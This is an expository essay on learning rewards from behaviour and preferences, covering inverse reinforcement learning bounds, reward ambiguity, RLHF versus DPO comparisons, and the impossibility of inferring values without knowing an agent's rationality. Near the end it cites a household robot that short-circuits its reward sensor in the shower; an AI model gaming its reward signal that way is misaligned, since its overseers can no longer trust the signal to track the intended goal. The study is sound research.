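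Complex policies can also be learned from few examples. Suppose an agent follows one of 10,000 lookup tables filled in at random. Almost every table takes about 20,000 bits to describe without referring to the list. Nine examples from different cells will identify the right table more than 95% of the time, because each example rules out about three-quarters of the remaining wrong ones. These policies are far more complex than the goal-seeking ones but take fewer examples to learn.

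Philosophers of science disagree about how far such bounds support Occam's razor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the central question as whether a preference for simplicity helps us reach aims such as minimising error. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the 1987 theorem doesn't provide the justification people often take from it. The random tables seem to support him. The bound is tighter when the set of candidates chosen in advance is small, but it gives no reason to think that the agent's policy is in the set.

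*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a response to Herrmann, describes the setting of these results as constrained, with noiseless and independent samples. Demonstrations often meet neither condition. A robot's successive positions are next to each other, so forty moves north along one aisle may reveal little more than the first. Human experts also make mistakes, and a single mistake could eliminate the correct candidate.

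The bound does not depend on how the candidates are written down, so storing a policy as a table does not make it harder to learn. Li and colleagues illustrate a similar point with DNA sequencing, where laboratories reconstruct a string of three billion letters from fragments of about 500. The usual method merges overlapping fragments and may return a string twice as long as necessary. Li and colleagues count only the bits required to get from the true sequence to that string, which lowers their estimate of how many fragments are needed by a factor of about seven compared with counting every bit in the string.

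### A bound for rewards built from features

If the weights in a reward can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many candidates and the count above is useless. Abbeel and Ng have a bound for this case. It assumes k known features with values between 0 and 1, and weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Their method then needs no more than

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, each a complete run by the expert. The learner uses them to estimate the expert's average discounted total for each feature. The formula comes from requiring every estimate to be within ε/(2√k) of the true value, which keeps the combined error at or below ε/2. The other half of ε allows for an imperfect match between the learner's totals and the expert's.

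With γ = 0.99, a total can reach 100. Guaranteeing a score within 10 of the expert's with 95% confidence takes about 5,300 demonstrations for five features and about 100,000 for 64. The guarantee applies only to the score, not the weights.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which had a positive reward. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Their learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's moves in cells the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

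Abbeel and Ng credit the compact reward for this result, but two other learners in their experiment also beat the copying learner at first without using a reward. These learners chose one action, or one set of action probabilities, for each region. Abbeel and Ng attribute the early advantage to this restricted set of policies, but the two learners never matched the expert because the set didn't contain a good enough policy. The reward learner had a better restriction, and it also had the grid's transition rules, which the copying learner didn't use. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of knowing the environment.

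A driving simulation shows how little we can infer about the reward itself from the guarantee. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learner reproduced all of them. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The learned reward gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions a weight of 0.009. Because the collision weight is small but positive, a car following this reward would hit another vehicle rather than miss it, all else being equal, even though the driver had no such preference.

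### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Even in the open grid, a learner can predict the agent's moves well without being able to identify its goal. If two possible goals are side by side in the top row, the agent goes north from anywhere below that row, whichever of them is the goal. From the rest of the top row, it heads towards the pair. The two policies can differ only in the two goal cells, and 123 random examples have at most a 2.4% chance of including either one. A learner that saw neither would predict nearly every move correctly but still have to guess the goal. A 95% chance of seeing at least one of the two cells takes about 15,000 examples.

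More data would eventually settle that case, but some ambiguities remain even when the learner knows the whole policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes only its units. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's total by c/(1 − γ), provided that runs never end. (If they can end, a bonus on every move gives the agent a reason to delay.)

Potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a whole run, starting in s₀, the added terms come to

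(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

If Φ is bounded, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the shaping term for rewards that depend only on the state and action. The term becomes γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which contains the transition probabilities P. A reward shaped for one environment and stored as a table therefore has the wrong shaping term for another, which is why the robot with the 99-point bonus ended up pushing against a shelf.

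Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward can't be detected from each kind of data, and compared them with the changes that don't matter for a given use. Potential shaping is harmless when the reward is used to train a new robot in the same warehouse, but it may not be when the warehouse is even slightly different.

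### Watching the agent in several environments

A learner can resolve some of the ambiguity by watching the same agent in other environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an ambiguity "representational" if two rewards yield the same optimal policies in every possible environment, and "experimental" if they do so only in the environments observed so far. They study rewards that depend only on the state, and exclude the all-zero reward by assuming that the agent has a goal. They prove that two such rewards always yield the same behaviour if and only if they are identical after being rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Potential shaping can therefore change an agent's behaviour in another environment.

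If the learner can design any environment on the same states, and sees the agent's full optimal policy in each, Amin and Singh can find the reward to any desired accuracy:

1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, the agent can either stay where it is or switch to the other state, so its choice reveals which state has the higher reward. One environment tests all the pairs at once.
2. Pair up the winners and repeat until one state is left, which has the highest reward. Find the state with the lowest reward in the same way.
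3. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
4. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is almost indifferent. The state's rescaled reward is then about 1 − α.

With 10,000 states, finding the best state and the worst state takes 14 environments each, and seven more determine every state's reward to within 0.01. The total of 35 is small, though each environment reveals about 10,000 choices. The procedure doesn't assume that the reward function is simple. It works equally well if every state has its own random reward, so a reward function with a long description can still be identifiable.

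Amin and Singh consider this degree of control unrealistic, and also look at an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid. If an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x, its behaviour won't reveal a smaller reward at another cell, y. In one of their examples, the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y instead. They choose among possible mazes with a greedy algorithm that always picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of remaining rewards.

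Their tests on 10-by-10 grids also show the limits of preferring simple rewards. The true reward was sparse, with 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 in the remaining 94. They used Ng and Russell's rule, which favours sparse rewards, to infer the reward from a single maze, and tried many mazes and many strengths of the rule's penalty on large rewards. Even the best combination of maze and penalty strength got at least one cell wrong by more than 5 on average.

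*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also relies on varied tasks, and aims to generalise to new ones. It points out that the ambiguity remains even if a person actively helps the learner in a single environment, as in "cooperative" inverse reinforcement learning. These results all require the agent to act optimally, since an unknown planner adds another ambiguity.

### Choosing a reward by its structure

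When no other environment is available, a learner can still use prior knowledge to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this for rewards that may change over time in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. They assume that the learner knows the transition rules and that runs have a fixed length. The expert is a "maximum entropy" agent, which gets a bonus for varying its choices, so it takes every action with some probability and favors better ones.

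For such an expert, a formula gives every reward that fits the policy:

r_t(s, a) = ln π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)],

where ν can be any function of state and time that is 0 at the end, and E is the average over possible next states. If ν is 0 throughout, the reward is just the logarithm of each action's probability, which copies the policy much as a contrived reward does. The other two terms are potential shaping, with Φ = −ν. Choosing a reward here therefore means choosing a shaping function.

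One of their priors favours rewards that change as few times as possible. The algorithm starts at the end of the run and finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and repeats the process until it reaches the start of the run. Testing a stretch only requires solving linear equations, so the search takes polynomial time. Shehab and colleagues prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes.

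They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, runs of 50 steps and five changes of reward. The algorithm found all five changes when given the expert's exact action probabilities, but it needed a great many demonstrations when it had to estimate those probabilities. The last column shows how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance.

| Demonstrations | Changes found, on average | Match with the true stretches |
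|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With too little data, the algorithm always underestimated the number of changes. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the algorithm explains uncertain data with a simpler model. But it is a drawback for identifying the reward, since the simplest reward that fitted 200,000 demonstrations had only about one of the five changes. "Sparse" here means that the rewards changed rarely. Their descriptions were not short, because each reward started from a table of random numbers.

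Their other prior favours rewards that combine as few features as possible, without specifying the features beforehand. Minimising the number of features is hard, so they minimise a standard substitute, the nuclear norm of the table of rewards over time. They learned a reward from the expert's exact policy on an open grid and used it on two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. On the grid with barriers, the resulting policy had a log-likelihood of −1.252 on the true expert's runs, compared with −1.250 for the expert's own policy and −1.324 and −1.355 for two earlier methods. It also beat both methods on the sticky grid. This is good evidence that the right prior helps a reward transfer, but the prior was certain to be right here because the true rewards were mixtures of two features.

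### Planning less far ahead

A learner can sometimes predict better by assuming that an expert plans less far ahead than it does. Xu and colleagues studied learners that infer a reward using a smaller discount factor than the expert's. They argue that a shorter horizon leaves fewer candidate policies and so reduces overfitting. In their bound, the loss from limited data grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that can be optimal at the chosen discount factor. The bound also includes a loss from planning too short-sightedly, which shrinks as the discount factor approaches the expert's. The best discount factor can therefore lie between zero and the expert's.

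They also state a theorem that the number of possible optimal policies grows from one, at a discount factor of 0, to nearly all policies as the factor approaches 1. They assume only that each reward has a single best immediate action in every state, which isn't enough to prove this. For any policy, a contrived reward can meet that condition and make the policy optimal at every discount factor, including 0. If the learner may use any such reward, every policy is therefore possible even at a discount factor of 0. Their argument that only one policy is possible there works if the rewards also agree on which action is best in each state.

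The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid task, in which the expert's discount factor was 0.99, and counted the states where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. For two standard algorithms and every amount of data tested, the discount factor that gave the fewest errors was below 0.99. The learner could find a good value without knowing the true one, by setting aside 20% of the examples and checking which value predicted them best. With plentiful data, one of the algorithms made few errors even at very small discount factors, because it could match the expert step by step. A lower discount factor can help predict the expert's actions, but it understates how much the expert cares about the future, and the reward inferred with it may also be wrong.

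### The cost of testing a reward

The bounds on the number of examples ignore computing time. To test whether a candidate reward explains the observed routes, a learner normally has to work out how an agent with that reward would behave, which means solving a planning problem. On the walled grid, testing all 10,000 goals at 40,000 checks each takes 400 million checks, which a computer can do in seconds.

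Such a search soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Five driving features with 10-bit weights give 2^50, or about 10^15, possible rewards. If the expert's policy is optimal for one of them under a fixed tie rule, then by the bound for finite sets, about 377 examples are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. But finding a consistent reward by trying them all could require solving about 10^15 planning problems.

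Abbeel and Ng's method avoids this by using each result to choose the next set of weights. It solves one planning problem per round, and they prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In the driving simulation they ran 30 rounds. But in an environment as large as chess, even one planning problem is too large to solve exactly, so the learner has to use an approximate planner. A learner that just copies the expert's moves may need many more demonstrations, but it doesn't have to plan.

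A learner that already knows the agent's entire policy does not need to plan. It can compute the totals the policy earns under a candidate reward and check that no change of action in any state would improve them. Amin and Singh restate this test, which comes from Ng and Russell, as a set of linear inequalities. But demonstrations usually cover only some states, and the learner has to plan to work out what the agent would do in the rest.

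## Reward models and policies in language model training

Once a language model can imitate text, developers usually train it further on human preferences, which they collect by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They can fit a reward to these labels and then train a policy on it, or fit the policy directly. If rewards are easier to learn than policies, fitting a reward first should give better models from the same labels. It often does, but researchers disagree about whether the simplicity of rewards is the reason.

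### Two ways to use the same labels

A language model is a stochastic policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which the model samples from a probability distribution. The rules of this environment can be written in one line, since each action only adds its token to the end of the text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and a finished answer y and returns a score r(x, y). They assume that the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores with the labels:

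P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each is preferred half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 points is preferred about 88% of the time. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy to maximize its average score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage.

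Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It relies on a formula for the best policy under a given reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore use the policy itself as the reward model, putting its probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusting them until they fit the labels.

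### Why fitting a reward first shouldn't help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and gives the agent a bonus for randomness instead. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and that reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions. A policy expresses a reward through the total log-probability of an answer's tokens. The proof is short:

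1. Both methods fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same labels and choose from the same set of functions, so they find the same best function r̂.
2. Because r̂ belongs to this set, it is the total log-probability of some policy π̂. This is the policy that direct fitting returns.
3. With the bonus for randomness, the best policy for any reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r.
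4. For r̂, this is just the probability that π̂ already gives the answer. Reinforcement learning therefore returns π̂ too.

A second theorem includes the reference policy and also assumes that the network can represent the best policies. Both results hold for any number of labels, however poorly they cover the possible answers.

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels used to train it. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any, because the reward model, rather than people, scores them.

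This resembles the earlier result that a policy and the simplest reward behind it have the same description length once the environment is given. Swamy and colleagues point out that Ng and Russell's classical argument for inferring rewards rests on an implicit assumption that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. In language model training the two sets are about equally large, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. The bound on the number of examples needed to learn from a finite set of candidates is therefore about the same for rewards and policies.

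### A controlled comparison on summaries

Published comparisons nevertheless tend to favour the two-stage method. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. Each model learned first from about 117,000 example summaries and then from about 93,000 pairs of summaries with human preference labels.

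They kept the two methods as similar as possible. The reward model started from the same trained network as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score, and was trained on the same labels. In the two-stage method, which they call online, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings and number of training steps as in the direct, or offline, method. Standard RLHF uses a different training algorithm and usually samples new answers throughout training, but this design isolates the effect of going through a reward model.

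When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the online method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the labels. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already gone through DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same labels. GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain the difference, because the online policies also did better on the mathematical objective both methods are supposed to optimise.

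Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations before proposing their own. One is that a policy learns more from its own answers than from answers it didn't generate. It's unclear what the policy would learn from them, though, because their labels are only a reward model's estimates. Another is that DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference. However, both methods used the same penalty here, and in earlier work an explicit extra penalty didn't fully close the gap.

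Another possibility is that redundant examples make a good policy easier to find, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. The researchers tested this by nearly tripling the set of prompts for online training, but the win rate barely improved.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data. In a maze example from Swamy and colleagues, a few routes that reach the exit, each labelled better than anything else, are enough to learn the reward, but learning the policy takes examples that show the best direction in every cell. To test whether this explained their results on summaries, they built a narrow dataset in which one policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the policy already trained with DPO, so varied data can't fully explain the results on summaries, even if it matters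 in mazes.

The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model also did better on familiar answers. It assigned a higher likelihood to the true labels in held-out preference data of the same kind as the training data than a policy used as its own reward model did. Adding a reference policy, as DPO does, made the policy's predictions even worse. The three methods ranked in the same order when each had to pick the best of many new summaries. Better generalisation may therefore be real, but it does not explain why two nearly identical networks learn differently from the same labels.

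### Simple verifiers

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the answer is a generation-verification gap, a difference in difficulty between producing a good response and recognising one. The policy generates responses, and the reward model acts as the verifier. They propose that when a task has such a gap, training first finds a relatively simple verifier. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple verifiers, while DPO searches all policies.

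Swamy and colleagues prove that when the reward models are restricted to any chosen subset, and reinforcement learning finds the exact best policy, the two-stage method gives the same result as fitting the labels directly with only the corresponding policies. The proof also requires the subset to contain the reward expressed by the best of those policies. Since the theorem holds for complicated subsets as well as simple ones, it doesn't show that training prefers simple verifiers. To support that claim, they rely on other research suggesting that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent much more complex ones.

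"Simple" has to account for computing time here. If only description length counted, the best policy could be at most slightly more complex than the reward, because the rules for adding a token are trivial. Swamy and colleagues measure simplicity by circuit depth instead. By that measure, the best policy can be much more complex than the reward, as proofs that some policies are hard to represent have shown.

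Their account also explains why treating a policy as a reward model might not make learning easier. A policy's score for a next token must reflect the rewards of all the answers that could follow. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and the answer is 53 tokens long, the first token leaves about 10^244 continuations. Converting such scores into a policy takes one line of arithmetic, but computing them from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem. DPO learns these scores directly, so on this view its task is as hard as learning a policy.

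There is some evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. This evidence is indirect, because a network's parameter count isn't the same as the complexity of the function it has learned.

### Closing the gap on purpose

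If the hypothesis is right, the online method should lose its advantage when writing an answer is no harder than judging it. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks.

In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. At the extreme, a one-token answer requires no planning, and the policy follows directly from the rewards. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, labelled them and judged the results. Adding online training to DPO raised the win rate by only about 1%.

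The other task made the reward more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect verifier would need a table containing the reference summary for every post, and anyone with that table could copy out the right answer. Online training did not improve the score. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not already reached the maximum.

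Both results match the prediction, which was risky because online training had helped in all the earlier experiments. However, each task also differed from those experiments in other ways. Two-word summaries may offer less room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model never saw the reference summary for a new post, so its rankings may have been too inaccurate to help. That would fit the idea that complicated rewards are hard to learn, but it wouldn't show that online training's advantage depends on how complex the reward is relative to the policy.

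The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear with unlimited labels, because enough data would determine the right policy everywhere. In the experiments, the advantage didn't shrink as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that summarisation probably needs far more labels than they had. That is possible, but it leaves the prediction untested. They claim only that their hypothesis has the least evidence against it.

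### Recognising an answer without being able to write one

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this explanation. They too find that policies used as reward models often rank new answers less accurately than separate reward models do. But they prove that a policy can learn to rank answers without learning to write good ones.

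Suppose each answer is either correct or incorrect. Start with the reference policy, multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The policy's implied reward,

β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

is now higher by exactly δ for every correct answer than for every incorrect one. The policy ranks all answers perfectly, yet it produces a correct one at most e^(δ/β) times as often as before. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy had one chance in a trillion of answering correctly, the new policy has at most about one in 45 million.

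Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every graph. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred answer listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer used an order that didn't. They trained both kinds of reward model from a one-billion-parameter Pythia network. On new examples, the separate reward model was right 98.0% of the time and the policy 99.3%. Yet the policy didn't write a single correct cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on.

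This means that policies need not be worse at ranking just because they also have to learn to write, which was how Swamy and colleagues had explained why separate reward models did better on held-out labels. Generation-verification gaps could still make DPO produce worse language models than RLHF, and Razin and colleagues accept that they may contribute to that difference. A policy can recognise every cycle and still be unable to write one, so fitting the labels may do little to improve the answers it produces. If none of 25 sampled answers is a cycle, even a perfect separate verifier has no correct answer to select.

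### Words and meanings

Razin and colleagues have another explanation for the difference in ranking. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to capture its meaning. Raising one answer's score in training also tends to raise the scores of answers with similar representations. With a policy, training raises an answer's score by making that answer's tokens more probable. This can make other tokens that would fit in the same place less probable, so the score of a paraphrase may fall.

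In a simple test, researchers asked models whether they agreed with various statements and trained them to prefer four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Separate reward models and policies used as reward models both ranked these answers perfectly on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the policies were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the policies' scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

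They also trained six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on general chat or on maths. The table gives the average accuracy in ranking pairs of new answers.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Policy as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
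| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward models most clearly outperform the policies when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. Among models trained on chat, the policies do better on maths and code. This counts somewhat against the idea that a separate reward model has learned a simpler and more general rule.

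Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on particular words might also help explain why DPO produces worse models. If so, a reward model could improve training without being simpler than the policy. But then it is less clear why the advantage disappears for two-word summaries. Razin and colleagues prove their starkest result for one-token answers, where a policy trained with fixed internal representations can only guess about tokens that never appeared in training. Shortening the answers shouldn't remove that problem, although a large collection of two-word summaries may contain most of the words that matter.

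### When a network can't represent the best answer

The equivalence theorems also assume that the networks are expressive enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyzes what happens when they aren't. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are limited, either method can do better, unless the reward model and policy network can express the same functions, in which case the methods perform equally well. So a two-stage method like RLHF may have an advantage because its policy network is too limited, even if the reward isn't easier to learn from few labels.

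RLHF's advantage over DPO can persist even with unlimited labels, whereas the simple-verifier hypothesis predicts, under its own assumptions, that more labels would close the gap. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the expected true reward below its starting value, while RLHF would raise it if the reward model were accurate. DPO's outcome also depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, and a different mix can reverse it.

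*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also constructs a task in which RLHF needs fewer labels than DPO. Razin and colleagues note that the result requires unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward, which makes it weaker evidence than it may seem for the belief that rewards are easier to learn.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy under RLHF prefers the answers that people prefer. This can fail when the reference policy strongly favors the worse answer. Suppose it makes the worse of two answers 100 times as probable as the better one. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the best policy raises the relative probability of the better answer by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the worse answer is still about 13.5 times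 as probable.

The example shows that a policy can improve on the reference and still prefer the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases, but their formulas don't seem to support this. If people's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy under RLHF, even when it prefers the wrong answer. Their more practical concern is that DPO's training signal weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, so training may stall before the right answer becomes more probable. They propose adding a constraint that favours the preferred answer, and report that this improves results on standard benchmarks. These arguments don't depend on whether rewards are simpler than policies.

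### The rates 1/n and 1/√n

*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for learning a verifier, using robots that handle ambiguous objects. A closed door, for example, may look the same whether it opens by pushing or pulling. The robot generates several possible actions, and a verifier picks one, taking into account what happened on earlier attempts. In a simulation with doors, drawers and similar objects, the robot failed to open 2% of them, compared with 20% for a generator that had the same history but no verifier.

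To explain such results, they cite a theorem that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the reward lost by imitating n expert examples shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while a verifier's error shrinks as 1/n. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 would then divide the verifier's error by 100 but the imitator's loss by at most 10.

These rates come from Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, a study of language models that solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. The theorems have several conditions:

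- The expert's solutions to the same problem must vary. The lower limit on the imitator's loss is proportional to a measure σ of this variation, so it disappears if σ is 0.
- The verifier learns from true reward labels on the solutions. The imitator only copies the solutions.
- The true reward belongs to a finite set of candidates.
- To turn an accurate verifier into a better policy, the original model must produce answers of varied quality, so that some are well above its average.

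The 1/n rate applies to the verifier's error in predicting rewards. Li, Mao and colleagues also apply it to the reward lost by the policy, but that requires the last condition too. The door example meets the first condition because some experts push and others pull.

Setlur and colleagues show that a learner with reward labels can do better than one that only imitates. They don't assume that verifying is easier to learn than generating, and their result would hold even if the reward were very complicated. Swamy and colleagues cite this work as further support for their hypothesis, but it offers little evidence that simplicity causes the advantage, because the learner with labels has information the imitator lacks. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, both methods had the same labels.

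### Learning from labels and learning from behaviour

Learning a reward from preference labels is easier than inferring one from behaviour. Each label compares two finished answers, and the Bradley–Terry model specifies how the probability of preferring one depends on their rewards. Under this model, if 88% of raters prefer one summary to another, the preferred summary's reward is higher by about 2. Enough comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine every difference in their rewards. Only a constant for each prompt remains unknown, and it doesn't affect which answer is best. Fitting the rewards is an ordinary classification problem and doesn't require working out what an optimal agent would do.

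Someone who watches an agent act has much less information, because they see what the agent did but not how good the alternatives would have been. If the agent takes a long route to the loading dock, it may be penalized for taking the short route, may not know about it, or may have made a planning mistake. To choose between these explanations, the observer has to assume something about the agent's planner.

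Labels pose a similar difficulty, because the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how people judge, and raters may make systematic mistakes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't reasonable when the labels come from many people with different views. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three summaries as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

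## Inferring a reward when the agent's rationality is unknown

Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour usually fix the planner in advance. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and later methods allow for random errors. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone means to save money but overspends every month, a method that assumes random errors will infer that he likes overspending. Armstrong and Mindermann studied the general case, in which the observer has to infer the planner as well as the reward.

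In the easiest version of the problem, the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing by watching the agent for longer. It only has to find the planner p and the reward R that produced the policy, p(R) = π.

Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, uses a simple machine to show why it is hard to infer a reward when the agent's rationality is unknown. The machine presses button B₀ every turn until an outsider presses button X, which switches it to pressing button B₁. Pressing X again switches it back. We know the machine's whole program, but that doesn't tell us what it wants. It might want to press B₀, in which case X overrides its wishes, much as coercive brain surgery would. It might want to press B₁, in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X might change what it wants, so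 that it always presses the button it wants to press. An assistant with access to X should leave it alone in the first case and press it once in the second. In the third case, it makes no difference whether the assistant presses X.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward.

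So a person who walks to the bakery every morning may love bread, hate it or not care about it, since some planner turns each of these rewards into the same walk. The second half of the theorem, which is true by definition, is that if a planner can produce π, then some reward makes it do so. The greedy planner and the fully rational planner can both produce every policy, because for any policy we can contrive a reward that leads either planner to it. An observer can therefore assume almost any planner and find a reward to match.

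In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior P(p) over planners, this quantity is undefined, so behaviour is not evidence for any reward over another. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

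Amin and Singh resolved other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in many environments. That doesn't help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because a planner can ignore its reward in every environment.

### Half of the greatest possible loss

An assistant that doesn't know the reward may be unable to find a policy that is safe under every possible reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already ruled out such a policy in a similar setting, where the agent sees a reward signal that may be wrong. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false, or the shower really is that good and the reading for baking cakes is false.

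The regret of a policy is the difference between the best possible total reward and the total the policy earns. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. For rewards between −1 and 1, the argument goes like this:

1. Choose the reward R* for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart. Call their totals B and W, so the largest possible regret is B − W.
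2. Let the assistant's policy earn v under R*. Its regret is B − v.
3. Under −R* every total changes sign. The best total is now −W and the assistant earns −v, so its regret is v − W.
4. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

By the first theorem, R* and −R* both fit whatever the human did, so the observer can't rule out either.

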